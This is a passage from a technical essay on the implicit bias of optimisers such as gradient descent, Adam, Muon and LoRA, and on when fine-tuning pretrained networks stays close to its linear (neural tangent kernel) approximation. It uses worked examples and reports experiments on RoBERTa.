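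The derivation does not extend to larger batches, because the sign of a summed gradient generally differs from the sum of the signs of each example's gradient. In the running example, every feature is 0 or 1, so taking the features' signs leaves them unchanged. Sign descent on one example at a time therefore stays in the row space and ends close to (2, −1, 1). On the full batch, the first step is (η, 0, η), which makes the second output too high. From then on, the second weight falls while the other two rise, and training ends within about η of (1.5, −1.5, 1.5). Batch size affects which solution sign descent reaches, but not which one gradient descent reaches. Nonnenmacher and colleagues report the same dependence on batch size for adaptive optimisers on wide networks.

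Later in training, Adam's multipliers depend on the whole history of the gradients, and the sign approximation fails. Malladi and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

Adam also adds a small constant ε to the denominator, which can matter once the gradients are small. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) studies a simplified Adam that divides each gradient entry g by ε + |g|. This is nearly sign descent while the entries are much larger than ε, and nearly gradient descent with step size η/ε once they are much smaller. The gradient descent phase cannot remove the null-space component that the sign descent phase added. If the sign descent phase takes the running example to (1, −1, 1), the gradient descent phase ends at the interpolant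 nearest that point, (5/3, −4/3, 4/3).

The step size affects where the first phase ends, and therefore the final solution. Ghane and colleagues show this numerically for the simplified Adam and prove it for a related update. Gradient clipping shortens gradients above a certain length by multiplying the whole gradient by one number, so the update stays in the row space and the limit is still the minimum-norm interpolant.

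Ghane and colleagues also bound the distance between the adaptive and gradient-descent solutions by a constant times the length of w*. They conclude that if the pretrained weights are already close to the gradient-descent solution, fine-tuning with an adaptive optimiser need not give a very different one. But for small step sizes, their constant is at least 2.8 times λ_max/λ_min. The constant then exceeds 8 in the running example and 2,000 in the earlier near-contradiction, so the bound often allows very different solutions.

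### Three ways to measure a small change

Each of the three interpolants in the running example is the smallest by a different measure:

| Displacement | Squared Euclidean length | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value | Correction at (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 1) | **6** | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 9 | **3** | 3 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5, 1.5) | 6.75 | 4.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |

Which interpolant generalises best depends on the true displacement. If that is (3, 0, 0), the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute values matches it exactly, and the other two have squared parameter errors of 3 and 6.75. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, similarly find that for large random problems the best measure to minimise depends on the distribution of the true weights.

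Each of these measures defines a different form of steepest descent, in which steps lower the loss fastest for their length. Gradient descent is steepest descent when length is the Euclidean norm, and sign descent is steepest descent when length is the largest absolute coordinate. When length is the sum of absolute values, steepest descent is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight whose gradient is largest in absolute value. A method that is steepest descent in one norm does not necessarily find the interpolant that is smallest in that norm.

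Under squared error, this is not generally true. In the running example, the first and third weights have equal gradients at the start. If coordinate descent always breaks the tie by choosing the first weight, it reaches (3, 0, 0). If it chooses the third, the first step sets that weight to 3η. For η up to ½, coordinate descent never changes that weight again and converges to (3 − 3η, −3η, 3η). With η = ½, the solution is (1.5, −1.5, 1.5), which has the largest sum of absolute values in the table.

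Smaller steps would solve the problem here, but they don't in every case. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent on two training examples with three weights, measuring length by the ℓ_{4/3} norm, which lies between the sum of absolute values and the Euclidean length. Even as the step size went to zero, training did not converge to the interpolant with the smallest norm.

Mirror descent takes gradient steps on the transformed weights ∇ψ(w), then maps the result back to w. If the transformed weights start at zero, they stay in the row space of the feature matrix, so the limit is the interpolant with the smallest ψ. Steepest descent in a general norm has no such transformed weights, so this argument does not apply to it.

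### Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, sets every non-zero singular value of each weight matrix's gradient to 1. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show that Muon with weight decay solves a training problem that limits the largest singular value, or spectral norm, of each weight matrix.

Without weight decay, whether Muon leaves the row space depends on which weights it trains. In an output layer with several outputs, the gradient has the form ΦᵀE, where E is the matrix of predictions minus targets. Muon multiplies this gradient on the right by another matrix, so every column of the update stays in the row space of Φ. Ghane and colleagues prove that a smoothed version of this update reaches the minimum-norm interpolant.

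For an inner weight matrix, each example's tangent features form a matrix, and changing the update's singular values can take it out of the row space. If a single example has features diag(2, 1) and target residual 5, gradient descent reaches diag(2, 1), while Muon moves both diagonal entries equally and reaches diag(5/3, 5/3).

Minimising the sum of the stretches (the nuclear norm) tends to produce a solution with few non-zero stretches. Muon did not minimise it on the ten small random problems tested in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), where the nuclear norm of its solution was between 1.29 and 2.02 times the minimum. The paper also derives a theorem about how the stretches change, but it describes movement from one interpolant to another in a problem with the same structure as the output layer above. Muon cannot move this way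 when it starts from zero, because its updates stay in the row space.

### Why cross-entropy has no finite solution

Language models and classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the loss on one example is

ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))).

This loss falls as y·f(x) grows but never reaches zero. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some displacement moves every training output towards its label's sign, then lengthening that displacement brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite displacement minimises it. Gradient descent still stays in the row space, but it has no interpolant to converge to.

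The direction of the displacement does converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that it tends to the direction with the largest margin. The margin of a displacement of length 1 is the smallest value of yᵢφ(xᵢ)·w over the training examples. Equivalently, the limiting direction is that of the shortest w for which

yᵢφ(xᵢ)·w ≥ 1 for every training example.

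This happens because an example's influence on the gradient shrinks roughly like exp(−y·f(x)). As the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the updates.

This differs from regression on the labels because the constraints are inequalities. Suppose two examples have features (1, 0) and (3, 1), and both have label +1. The only displacement that gives both outputs exactly 1 is (1, −2), which has squared length 5. The shortest displacement that gives both outputs at least 1 is (1, 0), which makes the second output 3.

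With this kind of loss, optimisers do correspond to norms. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, on the exponential loss exp(−y·f(x)), steepest descent in any norm reaches the largest margin measured in that norm, from any starting point and with any small enough step size. If both data points in the running example have label +1, gradient descent tends to the direction (1, 1, 2), coordinate descent to (0, 0, 1) and full-batch sign descent to (1, 1, 1).

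Full-batch Adam also tends towards the largest margin in the largest-coordinate norm. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that, for some datasets, using Adam on one example at a time leads to the largest Euclidean margin instead. The cause resembles the batch-size effect in the running example. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin results to some non-linear networks, but assumes a decaying learning rate and, for Adam, ε = 0.

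### What this means for short runs

Fine-tuning usually ends long before these limits matter, because the displacement grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. In the running example, with both labels +1, pretrained outputs of zero and η = ⅓, both training outputs are about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 13.8 after a million.

The starting point therefore still matters. Suppose the displacement started at (1, 1, −1), in the null space. At a new input with features (0, 0, 1), the start would contribute −1 to the correction, while training would contribute 4.6 after 1,000 steps and 9.2 after a million. The start does not affect the direction in the limit, but its null-space component can still change predictions over a typical run.

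A short run resembles regression with early stopping because the updates have the same form. If we recode the labels as 0 and 1, the update is again w_{t+1} = w_t + ηΦᵀe_t, but each entry of e_t is now the label minus the predicted probability. A penalty on displacement also gives a finite solution, as do labels that are probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For a label of 0.9, for example, the loss is lowest at an output of ln 9, or about 2.2, so gradient descent can again converge to a minimum-norm interpolant.

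*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) shows that Muon as implemented can have a different limit from exact Muon. Exact Muon tends to the largest margin in the spectral norm. Standard implementations approximate it by dividing the gradient by its length plus ε = 10⁻⁷ and then applying a polynomial five times. When the gradient is tiny, the result is almost proportional to the gradient, so Muon behaves like gradient descent. The paper proves that the limit is then the largest Euclidean margin.

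But the polynomial has a slope of 3.4445 at zero, so applying it five times multiplies a very small input by about 485. Muon therefore resembles gradient descent only when the gradient's length is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For cross-entropy and feature vectors of length at most 1, the theorem also requires a step size below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both numbers are far too small for ordinary fine-tuning, so the theorem does not predict where a real run will end.

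### LoRA as a random projection

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each m × n weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B is m × k, A is k × n and the rank k is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and k = 8, this leaves 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. A starts with random entries and B starts at zero, so BA is initially zero and fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model.

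The zero start also simplifies the tangent features. The layer turns its input x into h = Wx + BAx. Let d be the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to h. The derivatives of the output are then:

- dxᵀ with respect to W, in full fine-tuning
- d(Ax)ᵀ with respect to B
- Bᵀdxᵀ with respect to A, which is zero because B is zero.

LoRA's features are therefore the full features multiplied by Aᵀ, which replaces x with Ax, a random projection from n dimensions to k. For two training examples i and j, the kernel entry changes from (dᵢ·dⱼ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) to (dᵢ·dⱼ)(Axᵢ·Axⱼ). If the entries of A have mean 0 and variance 1/k, the two kernel entries are equal on average over random draws of A.

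While this approximation holds, the minimum-norm proof applies to B, so gradient descent finds the smallest B that fits the data. The change to W is then a combination of the matrices dⱼxⱼᵀAᵀA, in which the random matrix AᵀA acts like the step-size matrix S from earlier.

The three weights of the running example form a 1 × 3 layer. With k = 2, the solution is (3, 0, 0) if the rows of A are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and (1.5, −1.5, 1.5) if they are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). With a larger k, AᵀA is closer to the identity and the solution is usually closer to (2, −1, 1).

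Malladi and colleagues turn this into a guarantee in their Theorem 7.2. It relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that random projections roughly preserve the inner products among a limited number of vectors. For one layer and N training examples, suppose the squared lengths of d and x are at most c. Then the probability that any kernel entry changes by c²ε or more, where ε is now the allowed error, is at most

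4N²·exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4).

The rank needed grows with the logarithm of N and does not depend on the size of W, but it can still be large. With 32 examples, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of success only if k is at least about 5,000, whereas people often use ranks such as 8 or 16.

The lemma is pessimistic, but the errors at low rank are not negligible. At k = 8, the random factor in a diagonal entry of one layer's kernel has a standard deviation of 50%. A network's kernel sums contributions from many layers with independent random matrices, so some of the error cancels. With 24 equal contributions, the standard deviation would fall to about 10%.

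The theorem also assumes that full fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent is already in the lazy regime, so it does not explain why LoRA works outside that regime. The proof calculates the features as if B stayed at zero throughout training, although B has to change for the model to learn. To show that LoRA stays in the lazy regime, Malladi and colleagues let k grow in proportion to the network's width, but in practice k is usually a small fixed number. The theorem does not cover Adam, because a random projection preserves inner products but not the signs that Adam's early steps depend on.

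## When does a network stay close to its linear approximation?

So far the features have stayed fixed by assumption. In a real network they change as soon as the weights move, and the linearised model is useful only if they change little. The next term of the Taylor expansion measures this change:

f(x; θ₀ + w) = f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·w + ½wᵀH(x)w + …

H(x) is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Doubling the displacement w doubles the first-order term and quadruples the second-order one, so every smooth network is nearly linear when w is small enough. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) use the term "lazy training" only for the less obvious case in which the network and its linearisation stay close until training stops.

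Malladi and colleagues describe two properties that together keep a network close to its linear approximation. Each step must change the output by about as much as the output's current gradient predicts, and that gradient must stay about the same as before training. Any smooth network has the first property if the steps are small enough. The second is harder to guarantee, because many small steps can add up to a large change in the gradient.

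### How much curvature is too much?

Let β be the fastest rate at which the feature matrix Φ changes, so that moving the weights by a distance d changes Φ by at most βd. (The size of a matrix here is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.) The minimum-norm displacement w* has length at most ‖r‖/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Moving that far changes Φ by at most β‖r‖/√λ_min. The smallest factor by which Φ stretches any vector in its row space is √λ_min, and dividing the change by this factor gives the ratio

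q = β‖r‖/λ_min.

If q is small, the features barely change, even in the directions where they are weakest. The same ratio limits the error in the outputs. On the straight line from zero to w*, the average change in Φ is at most half the final bound. At w*, the network's training outputs therefore differ from the linear model's by at most

½β‖w*‖² ≤ ½q‖r‖.

With q = 0.02, for example, the linear solution leaves at most 1% of the target residual unfitted in the real network.

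Misiakiewicz and Montanari use a similar argument to show that the network has an interpolant of its own near w*. They look for a displacement of the form Φ⁺(r + δ), where the correction δ has to cancel the curvature error. But the curvature error itself depends on δ, so they need a δ that reproduces itself. A fixed-point theorem guarantees one if

4β‖w*‖ ≤ √λ_min,

which holds whenever q is at most ¼. At the limit of this condition, the correction to the displacement can be as long as w* itself, so the linear solution may be a poor guide. If the ratio β‖w*‖/√λ_min is 0.01, the correction is at most about 1% of w*.

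The condition allows β up to about 0.10 in the running example, but only up to about 0.0009 in the near-contradiction from earlier. A network smooth enough to stay in the lazy regime on other data can therefore leave it when two similar inputs have different target residuals.

An interpolant near w* need not be the one that training reaches. For squared error and a network whose initial output is zero, Chizat and colleagues guarantee that gradient descent with infinitely small steps fits the data exponentially fast if

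32β‖r‖√λ_max/λ_min^(3/2) < 1.

This condition is stricter than q ≤ ¼ by a factor of 8√(λ_max/λ_min), which is about 14 in the running example and 230 in the near-contradiction.

### Short runs can tolerate more

These conditions depend on λ_min because they cover training until every pattern in the residual is fitted. Fine-tuning often stops long before then, and the slowest patterns would have required the longest displacements. Chizat and colleagues therefore also ask what happens in a single gradient step. They compare the relative fall in the loss with the relative change in the features. For squared error, the loss falls much faster than the features change if

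κ = β‖r‖/λ_max

is much smaller than 1. This ratio contains the largest eigenvalue instead of the smallest. In the near-contradiction it is about 800 times smaller than q.

If training runs for N steps of size about 1/λ_max, then by their Theorem 2.3 the outputs of the network and the linear model differ by at most roughly N²κ‖r‖. The guarantee from a small κ therefore weakens as training continues. Keeping the bound at 1% of the target residual requires κ = 10⁻⁴ for ten steps and κ = 10⁻⁸ for a thousand. The bound is loose, but it doesn't get worse when λ_min is tiny, so it can be the more informative of the two on large problems. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails them may still behave linearly.

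### Three routes to a small ratio

A network with one weight and one training example shows how q can become small. Let the output change by aw + ½bw², where a is the slope at the pretrained weight and b is the rate at which the slope changes. The linear model ignores the second term and sets w = r/a.

| Case | Slope a | Curvature b | Target residual r | Linear solution w | Actual output change | Overshoot |
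|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 25% |
| Less curvature | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 2.05 | 2.5% |
| Output scaled up tenfold | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.05 | 2.5% |
| Smaller residual | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.205 | 2.5% |

Increasing the width reduces the curvature, increasing the output scale multiplies the slope and the curvature by the same factor, and pretraining on a related task reduces the residual. Each change reduces q from 0.5 to 0.05.

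Scaling the output by α keeps the network closer to its linear approximation as α grows, because it multiplies β by α but K by α². If the residual stays the same size, q shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Chizat and colleagues prove that, for a network with an initial output of zero and a fixed training time, the weights move a distance of order 1/α from their starting point, and their distance from the linear model's weights is of order 1/α². The gap between the two models' weights therefore shrinks faster than the distance either model moves.

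The initial output has to be near zero because α would otherwise multiply the starting error too. In a pretrained model, one could avoid this by scaling only the change in the output, f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀). Ordinary fine-tuning has no factor α, but large initial weights can scale up the output unnoticed. In a ReLU network with q layers and no constant terms, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^q. Training then becomes lazier if the initial output is kept small. Lazier training is not always desirable. Chizat and colleagues found that two-layer networks trained from larger random weights generalised worse on data from a small network of the same kind.

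### Why width helps

Lee and colleagues prove that a wide enough network, trained with a learning rate below a critical value, stays within a distance of order 1/√m of its linearised trajectory, where m is the width. We can see why in a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum over its m hidden units, divided by √m. Each unit contributes an amount of order 1/m to an entry of K, so the total stays about the same as m grows.

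As the width m grows, the kernel stays about the same but the curvature shrinks. Second derivatives link only weights that belong to the same hidden unit, so the curvature term is a sum of separate pieces, one per unit, each divided by √m. For a change in the weights of a given length, this sum is at most of order 1/√m.

The weights of a wider network also move less relative to their size. The displacement that fits the data has about the same length at every width m. A matrix between two hidden layers has m² entries, so its length grows like m and its relative change should shrink like 1/m. The lengths of the input and output matrices grow like √m, so their relative changes should shrink like 1/√m. Lee and colleagues measured these rates in networks with three hidden layers after 131,072 steps on 128 handwritten digits. The change in the empirical kernel also shrank at a rate closer to 1/m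 than to the 1/√m that their theory guarantees.

Width has this effect only if the output is scaled suitably. Chizat and colleagues consider a sum of m random units multiplied by a factor c, and show that the average κ is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(mc).

With c = 1/√m, both terms shrink as the network gets wider. With c = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, so the bound no longer implies that the network becomes lazy. For 10,000 units, ignoring constants, both terms are 0.01 with c = 1/√m, while with c = 1/m they are 0.01 and 1. The infinite-width limit with c = 1/m is instead the mean-field limit, in which the features can continue to change.

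In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) list other conditions that the infinite-width result needs, including independent random initial weights, infinitely small learning rates, unlimited training time and squared-error loss. They trained networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer on simulated data with 15 input dimensions, and compared them with regression on the corresponding infinite-width kernels. Over 50 trials, the networks' average error was 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, compared with about 0.063 for most of the kernels. Adding a layer lowered the network's error by about 7% but hardly changed the error of the best kernels.

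These results show that great width alone doesn't make the textbook kernel predictor accurate, but they don't test the linear approximation on its own. Kernel regression starts from an output of zero, whereas a random network starts from a random function, and training doesn't change the null-space part of that function even in an exactly linear model. Training at a learning rate of 0.002 may also have left some slowly learned patterns unfitted. A fairer test would compare each network with its own linearisation, started from the same weights and trained for the same time.

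The proofs that width reduces curvature assume random weights, so they do not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights.

### When the pretrained model almost solves the task

Fine-tuning has an advantage over training from scratch because r may already be small. The displacement is proportional to r, and the leading curvature error is proportional to its square. A model that needs only a small correction can therefore be in the lazy regime even if its pretraining was not.

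Malladi and colleagues formalize this idea in their Theorem 5.5. They use the output derivative, which is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the network's output. For squared error with the factor ½, this is minus the training residual. For cross-entropy with two classes, it is the predicted probability minus the correct one. A small output derivative means that the network's prediction on that example needs only a small change.

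They then imagine pretraining wider and wider networks with the same data, optimiser and architecture. They call a task natural for this pretraining scheme if the output derivative before fine-tuning tends to zero on every example as the width goes to infinity. In other words, an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task perfectly.

A good prompt makes this assumption plausible. The earlier prompt, in which the model completes "This is" with "great" or "terrible", makes classification a special case of filling in missing words, which a wider model should do better. An unsuitable prompt lacks this advantage. For a dataset of questions sorted by type, the prompt was a single colon, and Malladi and colleagues suspect that this gives the model too little information about what to predict.

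A task is not natural if fine-tuning starts with a random new output layer. The layer's first predictions are unrelated to the labels, so the output derivative does not tend to zero, however good the pretrained features are. A layer that starts at exactly zero has the same problem, since r is then the full label. Training the new layer on frozen features first, as Malladi and colleagues do in their standard set-up, reduces the initial error. But the theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that fine-tuning starts from the pretrained network without replacing or adding anything.

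If the task is natural, the theorem guarantees both the linear response to each step and the fixed gradients in the infinite-width limit. The changes in the output tend to zero in this limit, so a small absolute error would not show that the linear model is accurate. Malladi and colleagues therefore divide both sides of the comparison by the largest initial output derivative, which requires the linear model to predict the change accurately relative to its size.

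They illustrate the proof with a linear network f(x) = v·WUx, in which training changes the matrices W and U but not v. One step changes the output by

v·(ΔW)Ux + v·W(ΔU)x + v·(ΔW)(ΔU)x.

ΔW and ΔU are each proportional to the output derivative, so the first two terms are proportional to it and the last is proportional to its square. During pretraining, the output derivative is not small, so all three terms can be similar in size. The last term comes from changing both layers at once, which a linear model cannot represent. If fine-tuning starts with an output derivative 100 times smaller, the last term becomes 100 times smaller relative to the other two.

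For general networks, Malladi and colleagues use the fact that a smaller output derivative has the same effect on a gradient step as a smaller learning rate. Yang and Hu had already shown how the learning rate must shrink with width for a network to enter the lazy regime. Malladi and colleagues show that a vanishing output derivative also puts a network in this regime, even if it learned features during pretraining.

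### What the infinite-width limit assumes

The theorem applies to many architectures, including transformers, under several assumptions. The outputs and hidden activations must stay bounded as the width grows, and training must still be able to change the output. The non-linearity must be smooth, and the weights must have been initialized as independent Gaussians before pretraining. The number of training steps must also stay fixed as the width goes to infinity. The minimum-norm result describes the limit of infinitely many steps, so the theorem alone does not show that a wide pretrained model ends at the minimum-norm interpolant.

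Measurements made before fine-tuning can partly test whether real tasks are natural. If a task is natural, wider models should tend to have smaller initial output derivatives. Malladi and colleagues compared two sizes of the language model RoBERTa, with widths of 768 and 1,024, on nine tasks with prompts. The average output derivative fell on four tasks, stayed the same to two decimal places on two and rose on three. The values lay between 0.25 and 0.56, which is far from zero given that guessing between two classes gives 0.5. The comparison gives little support to the premise that the error vanishes as models get wider, though it does not isolate the effect of width because the larger model also has twice as many layers.

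The theorem therefore explains how a good prompt could make fine-tuning linear, but it does not show that any particular model is wide enough. It also does not address the smallest eigenvalue of K for a finite network. Even if a model is right on nearly every example, its parameters may still have to move far if the remaining errors lie along eigenvectors of K with small eigenvalues, which gradient descent fits slowly.

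### Penalising the distance from the pretrained weights

Instead of hoping that the weights stay close to θ₀, one can force them to. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add the penalty ½s‖w‖² to the squared error ‖f(X; θ) − y‖², where X contains the training inputs and y the labels. With infinitely small steps, the displacement then follows

dw/dt = 2Φ(θ)ᵀe − sw.

Let G be the largest size that the feature matrix reaches near the pretrained weights. The first term has length at most 2G‖r‖, because the training error never exceeds its initial value. The second pulls the weights back with a strength proportional to their displacement. Theorem 2 follows directly:

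‖w_t‖ ≤ 2G‖r‖(1 − e^(−st))/s.

Without a penalty, the bound grows as 2G‖r‖t. With one, it never exceeds 2G‖r‖/s.

Theorem 3 uses this to bound the distance between the outputs of the network and those of a linear model on the training set:

gap ≤ 2G²‖r‖(4β‖r‖/s + 1)[t − (1 − e^(−st))/s].

Theorem 4 covers the case where G and β hold only within a distance ρ of θ₀. A penalty s of at least s₀ = 2G‖r‖/ρ keeps the weights inside that region forever. With a weaker penalty, the weights are guaranteed to stay there only until time (1/s)·ln[1/(1 − s/s₀)].

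The bound in Theorem 3 behaves oddly for a measure of non-linearity. It keeps growing with time even after the penalised weights have stopped moving. As the penalty becomes infinitely strong, it approaches 2G²‖r‖t instead of zero. And if the network is exactly linear, so that β = 0, the bound is still positive because of the "+1" in the bracket.

The extra term arises because the proof in the appendix includes the penalty in the network's equation but not in the linear model's. The theorem therefore compares a penalised network with an unpenalised linear model. Suppose the network is f = w, with a target residual of 1. The linear model ends at 1, while the penalised network ends at 2/(2 + s). The gap grows with the penalty strength s, from 0.5 at s = 2 to 0.9 at s = 18, even though the network has no curvature.

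Giving both models the same penalty repairs the argument. Write D = 2G‖r‖/s for the longest possible displacement. The kernel can then change by at most 2GβD, which pushes the two sets of outputs apart at a rate of at most 4GβD‖r‖. Curvature also alters the effect of the penalty on the network's outputs, by at most ½sβD². Meanwhile, the penalty closes any gap at a rate of s times its size. For penalties of at least s₀, the gap therefore never exceeds

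4GβD‖r‖/s + ½βD² = 10G²β‖r‖²/s².

This bound does not grow with time, falls as the penalty gets stronger, and is zero for a linear network.

But the linear model now converges to a ridge solution, which leaves a fraction s/(s + 2λ) of each pattern unfitted. To fit even the slowest pattern well, s must be much smaller than 2λ_min. Both requirements can hold only if q is much smaller than λ_min/G², which is at most λ_min/λ_max. This is stricter than requiring q to be small. A penalty can keep fine-tuning close to linear, but this guarantee allows an almost perfect fit only for a network that would have been nearly linear without the penalty.

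In practice, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues switch the penalty off when the gradient of the training error has a negative inner product with the displacement. In a linear model trained from zero with small steps, this inner product is negative until the data are fitted, because the fitted part of each pattern has the same sign as the part that remains. The rule would therefore never apply the penalty to such a model. Theorems 3 and 4 assume a constant penalty, so they describe a different procedure.

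The constants are also hard to check. G describes how quickly the outputs change as the weights move, but the appendix estimates how quickly the outputs change from one input to another, with the weights perturbed by various amounts. The largest estimate rises by less than 2% over the range of displacements seen in training. This is reassuring about the model's stability, but it does not measure G or β, which are needed to calculate s₀ for a real model.

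A separate problem affects the kernel regression that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use to predict the results of fine-tuning. Their formula for the fitted function is

f*(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σI)⁻¹y,

where k(x) holds the inner products between the features of x and those of the training examples, and σ is the ridge strength. This fits the labels y from an output of zero. The linearised model would instead add k(x)ᵀ(K + σI)⁻¹r to the pretrained output f(x; θ₀). The two formulas agree if the pretrained output is zero everywhere, but generally not otherwise. With a very large σ, their formula predicts an output of zero, whereas a heavily penalised network keeps its pretrained output.

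The same substitution applies to their bounds on the training error, which are proportional to ‖y‖². If a pretrained model already fits every training example exactly, its error is zero, yet the lower bound is positive for any non-zero labels. Replacing y with r fixes this and makes the bounds depend on how much of the task the model has already learned.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their analysis of linearity applies only to fine-tuning with an explicit penalty. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes has a similar bias towards the pretrained weights, but leave a bound for that case to future work.

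## What have tests on pretrained models found?

The guarantees in the previous section depend on constants, such as β and λ_min, that are hard to measure in a large network. Direct tests avoid the need to measure them by fine-tuning a network and comparing it with its linear approximation. There are several ways to compare the two, and the results don't always agree.

### How to test a run

The test that needs the least compute takes the final displacement w from an ordinary fine-tuning run, evaluates the linearised model at w, and compares its outputs with the fine-tuned network's on new inputs. Computing φ(x)·w requires a modified forward pass called a Jacobian-vector product, which uses about as much compute as running the original network, according to Achille and colleagues. Because w comes from the real run, the test shows how much curvature matters at the end point, but not whether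 the linear model would have reached that point on its own.

One can check whether the features changed by computing K before and after fine-tuning. Each matrix requires a backward pass for every example and every output, then all the inner products of the resulting gradients. A classifier has one output per class, so with C classes and k examples per class, K has C²k rows. For k = 64, that is 256 rows with two classes and 2,304 with six.

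One can also compare two trained models. Training the linearised model from zero displacement takes about as much compute as training the network. Kernel regression is quick to solve, but it requires K and the inner product of each test example's features with each training example's features.

The one-weight network from the previous section shows how these tests can disagree. Its output changes by 2w + ½w², and the target residual is 2. Training the network gives w ≈ 0.83, while training the linearised model gives w = 1. Both fit the example exactly, so they make the same prediction on it. But at w = 0.83 the linearised model changes the output by only 1.66, 17% too little, and the kernel has doubled from 4 to 8.

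### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Most experiments compare accuracies, which show even less about how two models differ than their outputs do. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of test inputs can disagree on up to 20% of them. They can also predict the same class for every input while one is far more confident than the other.

Malladi and colleagues treat similar accuracy between kernel regression and fine-tuning as necessary but not sufficient for the linear model to describe fine-tuning. If kernel regression does as well as fine-tuning, the pretrained gradients contain enough information to solve the task, but fine-tuning may still have solved it differently.

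Malladi and colleagues also used validation data to tune their kernel regression, choosing the ridge strength, the scaling of the labels and whether to include the pretrained model's output. Some of these choices give a predictor that no linearised fine-tuning run would produce, so a good score may be weak evidence about such a run.

### Fourteen tasks on RoBERTa

Their 2023 experiments are still a useful baseline, although the model, RoBERTa-base, has only 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it with prompts on 14 text classification tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per class and five random training sets of each size. A training set showed "kernel behaviour" if it met three criteria:

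- Kernel regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.
- The linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, achieved at least 50% of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The entries of K changed by an average relative distance of less than 2.

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 also showed kernel behaviour. The accuracies with stochastic gradient descent differ greatly between tasks:

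| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review favourable?) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subj (is a sentence subjective?) | 88.5% | 88.6% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 59.2% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| TREC (what type of question is this?) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

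Increasing the data to 512 examples per class narrowed the gap to 9 percentage points on TREC but widened it to 11 on MNLI.

The accuracy threshold is easy to meet on tasks that the pretrained model can already do. On CR, a set of customer reviews, the model was 86.2% accurate before fine-tuning. With 16 examples per class, the threshold of 90% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 84.0%, so a kernel that did no better than the pretrained model would have met it. On MNLI, by contrast, the kernel's average accuracy was 89.5% of the fine-tuned model's, just below the threshold.

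The threshold for changes in K is even looser. If every entry tripled, the average relative distance would be 2. The one-weight network would meet all three criteria even though its kernel doubled. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

On SST-2, the entries of K changed by an average of 39% with 16 examples per class and 66% with 64. On TREC, the averages were 287% and 963%, though the second figure varied enormously between training sets. So even on SST-2, the features were not fixed in the strict sense the theory requires. But these percentages can overstate the effect on the solution, because entries near zero can have huge relative changes, and multiplying all of K by a constant changes the training speed but not the minimum-norm interpolant.

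### How much of the improvement is linear?

Evaluating the linearised model at the fine-tuned weights gives a more informative comparison. These are the results for Adam with 64 examples per class:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linearised model | Fine-tuned model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five ratings) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
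| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

On these tasks, the linear model tends to do worse when fine-tuning improves the pretrained model more. This is expected if larger improvements require moving the parameters further, since curvature then has more effect. Subj is an exception. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from below 55% to about 87%, but the task still showed kernel behaviour.

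With 16 examples per class, the linearised model's accuracy on MNLI was 43.6%, lower than before fine-tuning, while the network's rose to 56.8%. A linear model that used the same displacement would have predicted that fine-tuning reduced accuracy.

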